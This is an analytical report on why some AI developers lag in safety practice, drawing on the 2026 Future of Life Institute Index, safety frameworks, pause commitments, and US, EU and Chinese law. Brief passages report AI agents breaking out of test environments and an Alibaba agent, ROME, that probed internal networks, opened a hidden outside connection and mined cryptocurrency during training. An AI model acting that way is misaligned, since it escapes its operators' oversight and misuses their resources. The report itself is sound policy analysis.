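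Human uplift trials take more resources, mainly time. Anthropic ran two for Claude Opus 4.6 but none for its successor, Opus 4.7. The company says that by the time a long laboratory study ends, more powerful models are already out. Companies can share the expense, as they did when the Frontier Model Forum co-funded a trial by Panoplia Laboratories. The trial measured how much AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with laboratory work compared with internet access alone.

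The table below puts thirteen measures in rough order of expense. The order is a judgement, and the last column covers evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Measure | Likely expense | Companies that took it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the Seoul commitments | A signature | All except Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek |
| Publish the standing instructions given to a model | Almost none, since the text exists | Anthropic, and xAI in part |
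| Answer the Index's survey | Days of staff time | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai |
| Publish a whistleblowing policy | Lawyers' time | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Publish a description of how models should behave | Weeks of staff time | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Publish a safety framework | Weeks or months of staff time | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| Name in the framework who decides on releases | Almost none once the framework exists | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta |
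| Test the flagship model for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks | Staff, experts and computing | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| Test how well the flagship does AI research by itself | More staff and computing | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Have outsiders test the flagship before release | Fees and up to three weeks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
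| Run a human uplift trial on the flagship | Participants, experts and months | None |
| Pay for an independent review of its own safety tests | Fees, delay and access to secrets | None |
| Promise in its framework to pause whatever competitors do | Possibly its place in the market | None |

Cost is hard to blame for the lag, because the lagging developers skip even cheap measures, such as writing down who approves releases. Of the seven cheap measures, Anthropic took all of them, OpenAI six, Meta four, Google DeepMind three, xAI two and part of a third, Z.ai two, Mistral one, and Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek none. The count is a little unfair to Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which have all signed a set of safety commitments published by a Chinese state research institute.

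Cost is a much better explanation for why no company, however good its grades, took any of the last three measures in the table. Leaders and laggards share this weakness, so it helps to explain why the best grade is a C+ but does little to explain why some companies score so far below others.

Cost explains the three middle measures a bit better. The top four companies took all three, while xAI took only the cheapest. xAI's biology tests are mostly standard questions, but a test of AI research requires running an agent on expensive chips for hours. Still, a company that can afford to train Grok can presumably afford that test too.

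Google DeepMind's record is the opposite of what cost predicts. It took all three measures that need experts, computing and outside testers, but fewer than half of those that mostly need someone to write and publish a document.

### Richer companies don't score higher

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta make far more profit than any independent AI developer. If money were the main obstacle to good safety practice, they should lead the Index, but Anthropic scores well above both. Alibaba Group is many times larger than Z.ai, but their scores are almost identical. In SaferAI's study, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon also score only about half as high as Anthropic.

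Anthropic is also rich, having announced a $65 billion funding round that valued it at $965 billion. The comparison therefore shows only that money doesn't determine the order among rich companies. Mistral and Z.ai may have less to spare, although Z.ai scored higher than the much richer xAI.

Google DeepMind has the same C+ as Anthropic for risk assessment, the domain that includes most of the expensive testing. It trails Anthropic by 0.7 grade points on safety frameworks and by 1.3 on governance, where it has a C- and Anthropic has a B. Spending more on tests wouldn't close the governance gap.

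### The hidden costs of publishing

Measures that cost little money can still create risks for a company. If it publishes its whistleblowing policy, employees and their lawyers can hold it to the text. Publishing a model's standing instructions may help people who want to get round them, and lets competitors read them. If a safety framework is precise, a regulator or a court can compare what the company promised with what it did.

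These costs are probably highest for the largest companies, which employ the most people and face the most lawsuits. This would explain why Google DeepMind described its whistleblowing policy to the Future of Life Institute in detail without publishing it. The company had already written the policy, so keeping it private only limited its exposure.

However, hidden costs can explain almost any gap after the fact, so the explanation should be checked against companies in a similar legal position. Anthropic and OpenAI operate under the same California laws as Google and Meta and face lawsuits of their own, yet they publish their whistleblowing policies. Legal exposure may be part of the reason Google DeepMind and Meta disclose less than the top two. It is a weaker explanation for Mistral and DeepSeek, which have far fewer American employees who could sue them.

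### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Losing ground to competitors may be the biggest cost of all, and Anthropic gave it as a reason for its retreat in February 2026.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used a scale of AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards Anthropic had to have in place once a model's abilities reached that level. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models got ahead of its safeguards. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left most of level 4 and above to define later. In May 2025 it activated the level 3 safeguards, which include tighter security and classifiers that block dangerous answers about chemical and biological weapons.

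Anthropic's promise to pause always allowed exceptions. At first, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy also let it lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that this clause was in a footnote. Many readers thought the pause commitment was unconditional, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

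Version 3.0 came out on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes keeping the level 3 safeguards, while protecting model weights from government hackers has moved to the second. Anthropic still says it will delay development if necessary, but only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

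In exchange, Anthropic promised to be more open. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally, and explains why it went ahead with them. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but doesn't have to meet. It promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost.

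### Would pausing alone make anyone safer?

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing is a collective action problem, where every company could be better off if all paused but none gains by pausing alone. The risk of a catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic stopped while others carried on, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

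Anthropic adds that some of the safeguards it once expected to need may be impossible for one company to build. It cites RAND, which says its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable government hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade governments to act, but its test results on biological weapons were too ambiguous to make a strong public case, and American politics shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

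Made-up numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if everyone carries on, 2% if everyone pauses, and 11% if Anthropic pauses alone, because a relatively careful company has dropped out of the lead. Pausing alone then looks like a mistake unless it might lead others to pause, by convincing governments and competitors that the danger is real. If it leads to a general pause with probability p, the chance of a catastrophe after Anthropic pauses is 2p + 11(1 − p), or 11 − 9p, percent. That is lower than 10% whenever p is more than 1/9. With these numbers, Anthropic is right to carry on only if it thinks a pause has less than about an 11% chance of leading the others to pause.

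Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that might have spurred action. They think a Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable while defending a release won't get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything, and they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

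They still ended up more positive than they began. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the escape clause meant the commitment had always been conditional. Keeping the promise and then using the clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic will do to a commitment it won't keep.

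Competition is a believable reason for dropping the pause, although Anthropic also makes money by continuing development and isn't a neutral judge of whether a pause would work. Competition doesn't explain why Anthropic left out less demanding commitments. Williams and Freund suggest setting a minimum number of staff or amount of investment for the Roadmap's safety goals, or requiring the board to approve the release of very capable models. Anthropic could do either without falling behind its competitors.

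### The same retreat at three competitors

| Company | Earlier promise | Position by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind | Delay only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | Release only models whose risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | Halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but possibly relax its requirements if a competitor doesn't have comparable ones |
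| Google DeepMind | "Would put on hold" release or development | No commitment to pause |
| Meta | Stop development at the "critical" level, and don't release at the "high" level | Develop or release "with mitigations" |

Under its April 2025 clause, OpenAI may relax its requirements only if it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, and its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind retreated in two steps. Version 2.0 of its framework said only that the company's response "may involve" a hold, and version 3.0 didn't mention a hold. Meta's new framework doesn't explicitly tie pausing to what competitors do, but Meta removed the only hard stop it had.

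One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks "across the board". The dates only partly support this. OpenAI added its clause ten months before Anthropic's change, and Google DeepMind dropped its commitment in 2025. Meta made its change on 7 April 2026, six weeks after Anthropic. Meta could have been following Anthropic's example, but it may have begun drafting earlier.

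The three leading companies have also said they would slow down together. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. None offered to go first, and they set the heavy condition that several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that others could verify. A company that believed in the danger and feared its competitors would say this, but a company that never expected to have to stop could also say it safely.

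Competition doesn't explain the gap between leaders and laggards nearly as well. The four companies that retreated from their promises have the best grades, and most of the others had never written those promises into a framework. A developer that is behind might feel more pressure to skip safeguards because it has to catch up, or less because it has no lead to lose. Because competition could explain either result, the grades provide little evidence for it.

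The competitor clauses give lagging developers influence beyond their own models. OpenAI can relax its requirements if another company releases a dangerous model without safeguards, so a careless developer can weaken the protections around OpenAI's models too. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers feared a race to the bottom for this reason.

### What legal deadlines changed

A legal duty to have a framework makes it more expensive not to write one, so new laws offer another test of the cost explanation. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must follow the framework they publish, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept similar duties.

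These laws can't explain why frameworks first appeared. Anthropic published its policy in 2023, eleven other companies followed, and legislators then built on what the companies had written. The laws also hadn't led Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai to publish a framework by June 2026. The four aren't necessarily breaking the law. SB 53 applies only to large developers of the most advanced models, and signatories to the EU Code can comply without publishing everything because they report to the EU's AI Office.

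The laws did change what existing frameworks contain. Anthropic now has a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for its legal duties. It defines large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths from a single incident or $1 billion in financial damage, close to SB 53's definition. It also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy covers neither, and version 3.0 had just removed its references to cyber operations. So Anthropic could afford to track those risks, and did so where it had a legal duty.

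Meta's April 2026 revision shows similar signs of the law's influence. In it, Meta promises staff a way to report "any specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which is almost the wording of SB 53. The new version also names the executives who decide on releases and adds loss of control as a risk. The revision probably contributed to the rise in Meta's Index score. But Meta's leadership had also changed, and reviewers noticed a shift in its attitude to the risks, so the law may explain only part of the rise.

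xAI and OpenAI had not replaced their frameworks since August and April 2025, respectively. This isn't necessarily a breach of SB 53, since companies must review their frameworks every year but update them only "as appropriate".

Meta removed its hard stop in the same revision that brought its framework closer to the law. SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds and how it decides on releases, but leaves the decision to the company. The EU Code goes further and ties decisions on development and release to whether the risk is acceptable, but each signatory sets its own standard for acceptable risk. Companies therefore wrote the descriptions required by law while dropping a promise that went beyond it.

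Anthropic and Meta expanded their frameworks within months of SB 53 taking effect, even though its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with a $65 billion funding round. This suggests that the cost of writing a framework was not much of a barrier.

The laws may also have made ambitious promises riskier. SB 53 requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, so a firm commitment to pause could become a legal liability that a vague one would not. No company has given this as its reason, and it can't be the whole explanation because OpenAI softened its framework before SB 53 became law.

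If competition were the main obstacle, companies should have welcomed laws that put the same burden on their rivals. Reviewers described Anthropic's stance on safety laws as generally positive, which fits its argument, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's as more hostile. OpenAI opposed SB 53 and backtracked on Illinois legislation within a month. A company can support national rules and still object to a different law in every state, but opposing binding rules makes it harder to believe that only competition stops it from doing more.

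Illinois will provide a better test of whether cost explains the lack of outside reviews. Starting in 2028, its SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have met their legal duties on safety frameworks. The developer may pay the auditor but can't tie the payment to the result, and it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If these companies manage the new audits without much trouble, expense will look like a poor excuse for not having paid for outside reviews earlier.

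## Mistral and the Chinese developers: four companies without published frameworks

Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had published no safety frameworks by June 2026, and expense is a poor explanation for this. Mistral is a French company whose chief executive publicly argues with people who warn of catastrophe. The other three are Chinese, and their government regulates AI closely but has set no binding rules on extreme risks.

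### Mistral's unkept promise

Mistral, which finished last in the Summer 2026 Index, was a very young company when it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. It says its first employee joined in June 2023 and its hundredth at the end of September 2024. In March 2025, a month after the frameworks were due, METR still listed seven signatories without one. Nvidia was on that list and has since published a framework. Being small may have slowed Mistral down in 2024, but Magic, a start-up, already had a framework by March 2025.

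The EU's AI Office may have seen more about Mistral's safety work than the public has. Mistral announced in July 2025 that it would sign the EU's Code of Practice. *The EU Code of Practice* explains that signatories must by default manage four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must write a framework, as well as a report on each model.

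But that part of the Code covers only models with "systemic risk", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* describes as the most advanced models on the EU market. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If Mistral's models qualify, the company should have a framework, and the AI Office should have a copy. Otherwise, Mistral doesn't have to give the AI Office one. Its promise in Seoul to publish a framework applies either way.

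### What Mistral's leaders think the danger is

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, is a former Google DeepMind researcher. In 2024 he compared the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, to a wish to create God. He was sceptical of both, according to TecnoAndroid's *Scetticismo e dubbi sull’IAG per il CEO di Mistral* (2024).

By 2026 Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, was talking more about his rivals' motives. In February he called extreme risks "science fiction" and warnings about them a calculated distraction, as ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε* (2026) reported. He said the real danger is that a few American companies will gain enormous influence over how people think and vote. In September, after rival developers disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments, he said the American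 safety debate had covered for some competitors' negligence. *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales* adds that he wants companies to concentrate on systems that can contain and monitor agents.

In October he blamed the break-outs on poor design and supervision. According to ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026), he said that AI is still software running on physical machines and that its operators can disconnect it. He said the main risk was concentration, with two or three companies controlling a technology that produces much of the world's economic growth.

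Mistral's leaders expect AI to become very powerful, but they don't expect anyone to lose control of it. Guillaume Lample, another co-founder and the company's chief scientist, said in May 2026 that general AI or superintelligence would probably appear very soon and that Europe must have access to it, according to tportal's *Šef europskog AI diva proturječi Papi*.

Mensch is probably right that better design and supervision would have prevented some of the break-outs. But his point about disconnecting AI applies poorly to his own products, because Mistral releases the weights of its best models and can't switch off the copies that customers run. An off switch also doesn't address the risk that a person uses a model to plan an attack.

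Mistral could test its models for the danger he considers most serious, AI's influence on voters, as some of its rivals do. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on two scenarios, one about suppressing votes and one about polarising a country's politics. Google DeepMind ran a study with human participants to see how far Gemini changes people's beliefs. The institute's entry on manipulation is "Not Mentioned" for both Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral may have run such tests privately, but it has published less about this danger than Anthropic and Google DeepMind have.

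### How the four companies' models behave

A company's disbelief in AI catastrophe shouldn't affect how it handles ordinary harms. The Institute's grading sheets include results from tests that outside researchers ran on the models in May 2026. The table includes Claude for comparison.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max | Z.ai's GLM 5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
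| HELM Safety: harmful requests, jailbreaks and bias (higher is better, maximum 1) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| AIR-Bench: refusing requests that regulations or company policies rule out (higher is better, maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| MASK: lying under pressure (lower is better) | 17.1 | 38.5 | 15.8 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| Attacks on AI agents (lower is better) | 44.5 | – | 75.8 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
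| Refusal of hazardous virology questions (lower is better) | 42.3 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 100 | 100 |

Mistral has the worst score in every row, alone or tied with DeepSeek. The gap is very large on AIR-Bench, where no other company's model scored below 0.77. These tests mostly cover everyday misuse and honesty, so disbelief in extreme risks can't fully explain the results.

Mistral told Axios that it leaves safety controls to its customers, and on that view a model that refuses little is a reasonable starting point. But DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM models are also free to download, and they refuse about twice as many of AIR-Bench's prohibited requests, so releasing weights doesn't force a company to ship a model that refuses as little as Mistral's. Mistral's scores are for a model it has since replaced with Large 4, which may do better.

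### Limited means, or a principle about responsibility

Mistral has less money than its American rivals. Mensch says Europe has enough talent but too little capital and computing power, which he calls a "balance-sheet problem", according to DC News' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*. Mistral also competes with cheap Chinese models. Ecosia, a German search engine, stopped using Mistral's models and said that switching to Chinese ones had halved its costs and improved performance overall.

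These pressures could explain why Mistral doesn't pay for months of laboratory trials or outside testing, but they explain the missing framework much less well. Mistral recently raised €3 billion, and The Telegraph India's *Founder of French AI startup Mistral pushes back against Pope's criticism* reports that it has a €4 billion plan to reach 200 megawatts of computing power by the end of 2027. Clubic's *Le patron de Mistral répond au pape sur la guerre de l'Europe* reports that €750 million was raised for a single French computing centre. Having several employees spend a few months writing a framework would take up very little of such a budget.

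Fear of falling behind is a better version of the cost explanation. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for the industry to pace itself, Mensch replied "Don't pace". TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l’appello a rallentare di Amodei* describes this as the view of a company that is chasing the leaders and would be stuck behind them in a collective slowdown. Mensch argues that large companies have an incentive to stress the risks because doing so helps them limit competition. Mistral also has an incentive, because it gains if governments think the risks are small. His statements are therefore weaker evidence of his private beliefs than they would be if he had nothing at stake.

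In its 2026 playbook for European policy, Mistral AI asks for simpler regulation "without sacrificing values" and complains of bureaucracy. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and a Mistral shareholder, had already argued for looser EU rules on AI to help the company grow. This lobbying doesn't show whether Mistral finds the rules pointless or expensive.

The remaining possible explanation is ideology. Mistral defends open models as a check on a few powerful companies, and the argument has merit because outsiders can study an open model in ways they can't study a closed one. But Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives the company zero for explaining how it gathers training data, and quotes its policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Releasing open weights also doesn't prevent a company committed to outside scrutiny from publishing its safety tests.

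Mistral's conduct fits better with a narrower principle, that customers are responsible for how they use its models. Mensch applies this to defence, which brings in 10–15% of Mistral's revenue, as well as to business. He has said of military customers that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". He accepts responsibility for choosing whom Mistral works with, but not for what they then do. A company that holds this principle has little reason to make its models refuse much, or to write down at what point it would stop.

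Disbelief in extreme risks probably explains the missing work on them, and the principle about customers probably explains much of the weak behaviour on everyday risks. Limited means explain less than either. The disbelief and the principle also save Mistral money, and how much that matters to its leaders can't be judged from the public record.

### What Chinese law requires

DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai work under rules that are stricter than US rules on many subjects but barely address extreme risk. The Future of Life Institute summarizes the relevant Chinese law on its grading sheets.

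China's binding national rules on algorithms and generative AI, including the Interim Measures of 2023, require a company to file its algorithms with the authorities and pass a security assessment before it offers a service to the public. The company must also keep records of where its training data came from, label AI-generated content, and make its models refuse certain requests. Several agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, enforce the rules. They can fine a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of its turnover, suspend its service, remove its app from stores or revoke its licence. The 50 million yuan figure alone is about seven times the maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53.

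National standards rank below these and are formally voluntary. One of them, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to carry out the security assessment that the binding rules require. Companies may legally use another method, but in practice they follow the standard because regulators refer to it when judging compliance. Draft rules carry no penalties, but companies often adjust to them early to stay on good terms with officials.

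None of this yet requires a company to test for the dangers that Western safety frameworks cover. The Institute found no binding national rule that explicitly addresses extreme risks from advanced AI or says how to assess them. The nearest candidates all fall short:

- Shenzhen's regulation of 2022 requires assessment of high-risk AI before use, but doesn't specify which risks. It also doesn't apply to these companies' models, which come from Beijing and Zhejiang.
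- A draft standard from Shanghai lists help with biological or chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as possible high-risk abilities. The part on what to evaluate then narrows to cyberattacks.
- The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a policy document, calls for regular tests of whether developers could lose control of their models, and for safeguards against weapons misuse. It is guidance, and nobody can enforce it.

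The government seems to intend to go further, and the Institute reads the Governance Framework as a sign that national standards on extreme risks are coming.

### How the rules shape what companies do and publish

Companies tend to do what Chinese law demands, most clearly on labelling. A mandatory standard requires every AI-generated file to carry hidden data that includes a tag identifying it as made by AI, a code for the provider and a unique identification number. The authorities have acted against companies that didn't comply. The Institute credits all three Chinese developers with marking AI-generated text because the law requires it. Of the six other companies, only Google marks its text.

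The results in the table fit this pattern fairly well. Alibaba's Qwen had the highest HELM Safety score among the eight companies' models tested, and Z.ai's GLM had the highest AIR-Bench score, just above OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both tests reward models for refusing requests that break rules. But all three Chinese models did almost as badly as possible on hazardous virology, a danger the binding rules don't cover.

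There are two reasons not to read too much into this. Google's Gemini scored 99.5 on the virology test, as bad as Qwen, and Chinese law played no part in that result. And DeepSeek, which is subject to the same rules as the other two, did clearly worse than Qwen on both refusal tests. The law seems to set a minimum standard on some subjects, and companies differ above it.

Chinese regulation also affects what outsiders get to read. A Chinese developer shows that it is safe by filing documents with an agency and passing an assessment. After that, publishing a framework brings little extra benefit at home. An American developer in 2023 had no such agency, so a published policy was the main way to show that it took the danger seriously. The Institute accepts part of this argument, writing that voluntary commitments may be scarce in China because regulators there have different expectations and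 developers have different ways of talking to them.

All three Chinese companies have signed commitments, published by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, to test their models' reliability in fields such as health care, finance and law, regularly try to break into their own systems, and strengthen their assessment of "frontier" misuse. The commitments don't include thresholds or a pause. One of the Index's reviewers dismissed them as "generic".

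### The charge of "complete passivity"

Summaries of Chinese law added to the grading sheets helped reviewers understand why documents might be missing, but in Summer 2026 the reviewers still gave all three companies an F for existential safety. They judged that deferring entirely to government guidance on highly advanced AI shows "complete passivity", and that the ratings of all three largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than any safety leadership of their own.

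The charge has some merit. If the government has no binding rules on extreme risks, a company that waits for the government to act does nothing about those risks in the meantime. AI capabilities are improving faster than standards bodies usually work, and a company knows its own models better than any ministry does.

The defence of relying on regulation is that binding rules may last longer than promises. The leading American companies wrote ambitious pause commitments, then weakened them when competition made them inconvenient. A Chinese company can't drop the labelling rules in the same way. Deferring to a regulator that enforces its rules is reasonable for the dangers those rules cover. But Chinese regulators have so far mostly discussed biological weapons and loss of control in drafts and guidance, so deferring to them is a poor plan for those dangers.

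The Institute also recommended, in almost the same words, that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each publish a framework, do their own safety research and set up a whistleblowing policy. All three could use that advice, but their records are quite different.

### Three companies under one law

Z.ai discloses the most of the four. It signed the Seoul commitments and answered the Index's survey, where it admitted that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. Reviewers credited it with safety research built into its products and some preparation for incidents. However, a Chinese government cybersecurity centre publicly named its chatbot for collecting more personal information than users had agreed to.

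Like Mistral, Z.ai broke its promise to publish a framework. The US government had put Z.ai, but not Mistral, on a trade blacklist on 15 January 2025, less than a month before the deadline, alleging that Z.ai's research was helping to modernise China's military. Z.ai disputes this. The blacklisting may have made it less interested in a pledge made alongside American companies, but it kept answering an American non-profit's questions, so it still cared about foreign opinion.

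Alibaba Cloud publishes no tests for dangerous abilities, but its researchers voluntarily described one failure in a paper introducing their training system. During routine training, an experimental agent called ROME began probing Alibaba's internal networks without being told to. It opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. The research team didn't notice, but Alibaba's firewall reported a burst of security violations, and staff found that they coincided with particular training sessions. Few companies have published such a plain account of an agent misbehaving.

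Reviewers may have given Alibaba Cloud slightly too much credit. Its entry on safety incidents includes several answers to the company survey, although Alibaba never returned the survey. The answers describe a plan for AI emergencies with a named commander, a live drill in the past year and a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. They are probably Z.ai's, because Z.ai's entry comes just before Alibaba's and reviewers praised Z.ai's incident response. If reviewers took them for Alibaba's, the error could have raised Alibaba's grade for current harms, and may partly explain why the two companies scored almost the same overall.

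Alibaba also differs from the others in keeping its most advanced Qwen models closed while giving away weaker ones. It has safety staff in both the Qwen team and the group's security department. With that much money and organisation, it could run the biological and cyber tests that Meta runs. Its leaders may doubt the danger, but a simpler explanation is that nobody with power over the company has asked for the tests.

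DeepSeek offers the least evidence of safety work. It didn't sign the commitments in Seoul or answer the survey, and the Institute's staff found no published tests of its V4 model for dangerous abilities. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million records that included users' conversations and access keys. DeepSeek had no security contact, so Wiz sent mass emails and guessed at employees' LinkedIn profiles. DeepSeek locked the database within about half an hour but never replied.

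The leak looks like weak organisation, at least at the time, when DeepSeek had just become famous and was growing very fast. But one leak is thin evidence about its work on catastrophic risk, because a small research company's database security may have little to do with how seriously it takes weapons risks. Disbelief in catastrophic risk and weak organisation explain DeepSeek's silence about equally well.

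### Regulation as a fifth explanation

Disbelief, cost, ideology and weak organisation are all explanations internal to the company. For the Chinese developers, a fifth explains the lag better than any of these alone: a company may do what its regulators require, disclose it to whomever they specify, and do little more. This predicts that companies will take even expensive measures if the law requires them and skip cheap ones if it doesn't.

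| Company | Explanation that fits best | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Disbelief in loss of control, and a principle that customers are responsible | Its leaders expect superintelligence soon and want to contain agents |
| Alibaba Cloud | Regulation | Described its agent's misbehaviour in public although the binding rules on extreme risks don't exist |
| Z.ai | Regulation, perhaps with limited means | Signed in Seoul and answers the survey |
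| DeepSeek | Regulation, with weak organisation or disbelief | Little evidence of any kind |

The four companies therefore lag for different reasons, even though the Index gives them similar grades for lacking the same document. Regulation can't explain Mistral's position, because the company operates under the EU's AI Act, one of the few laws that cover extreme risks, and still came last. It also can't explain the gap between xAI and Anthropic, which are subject to the same Californian law.

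Even within China, regulation explains the companies' similarities much better than their differences. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both scored almost twice as high as DeepSeek in Summer 2026. Z.ai also shows that Chinese developers can sign foreign commitments and answer foreign surveys, so DeepSeek's silence is partly its own choice.

If China adopts binding standards on extreme risks, the companies' response will help show whether this explanation is right. If all three begin testing their models for biological weapons and loss-of-control risks within months, as they did with labelling AI-generated text, the lack of rules was probably the main obstacle. If they file only the minimum and their models still answer nearly every hazardous virology question, the more likely cause will be disbelief in the risks or weak organisation.
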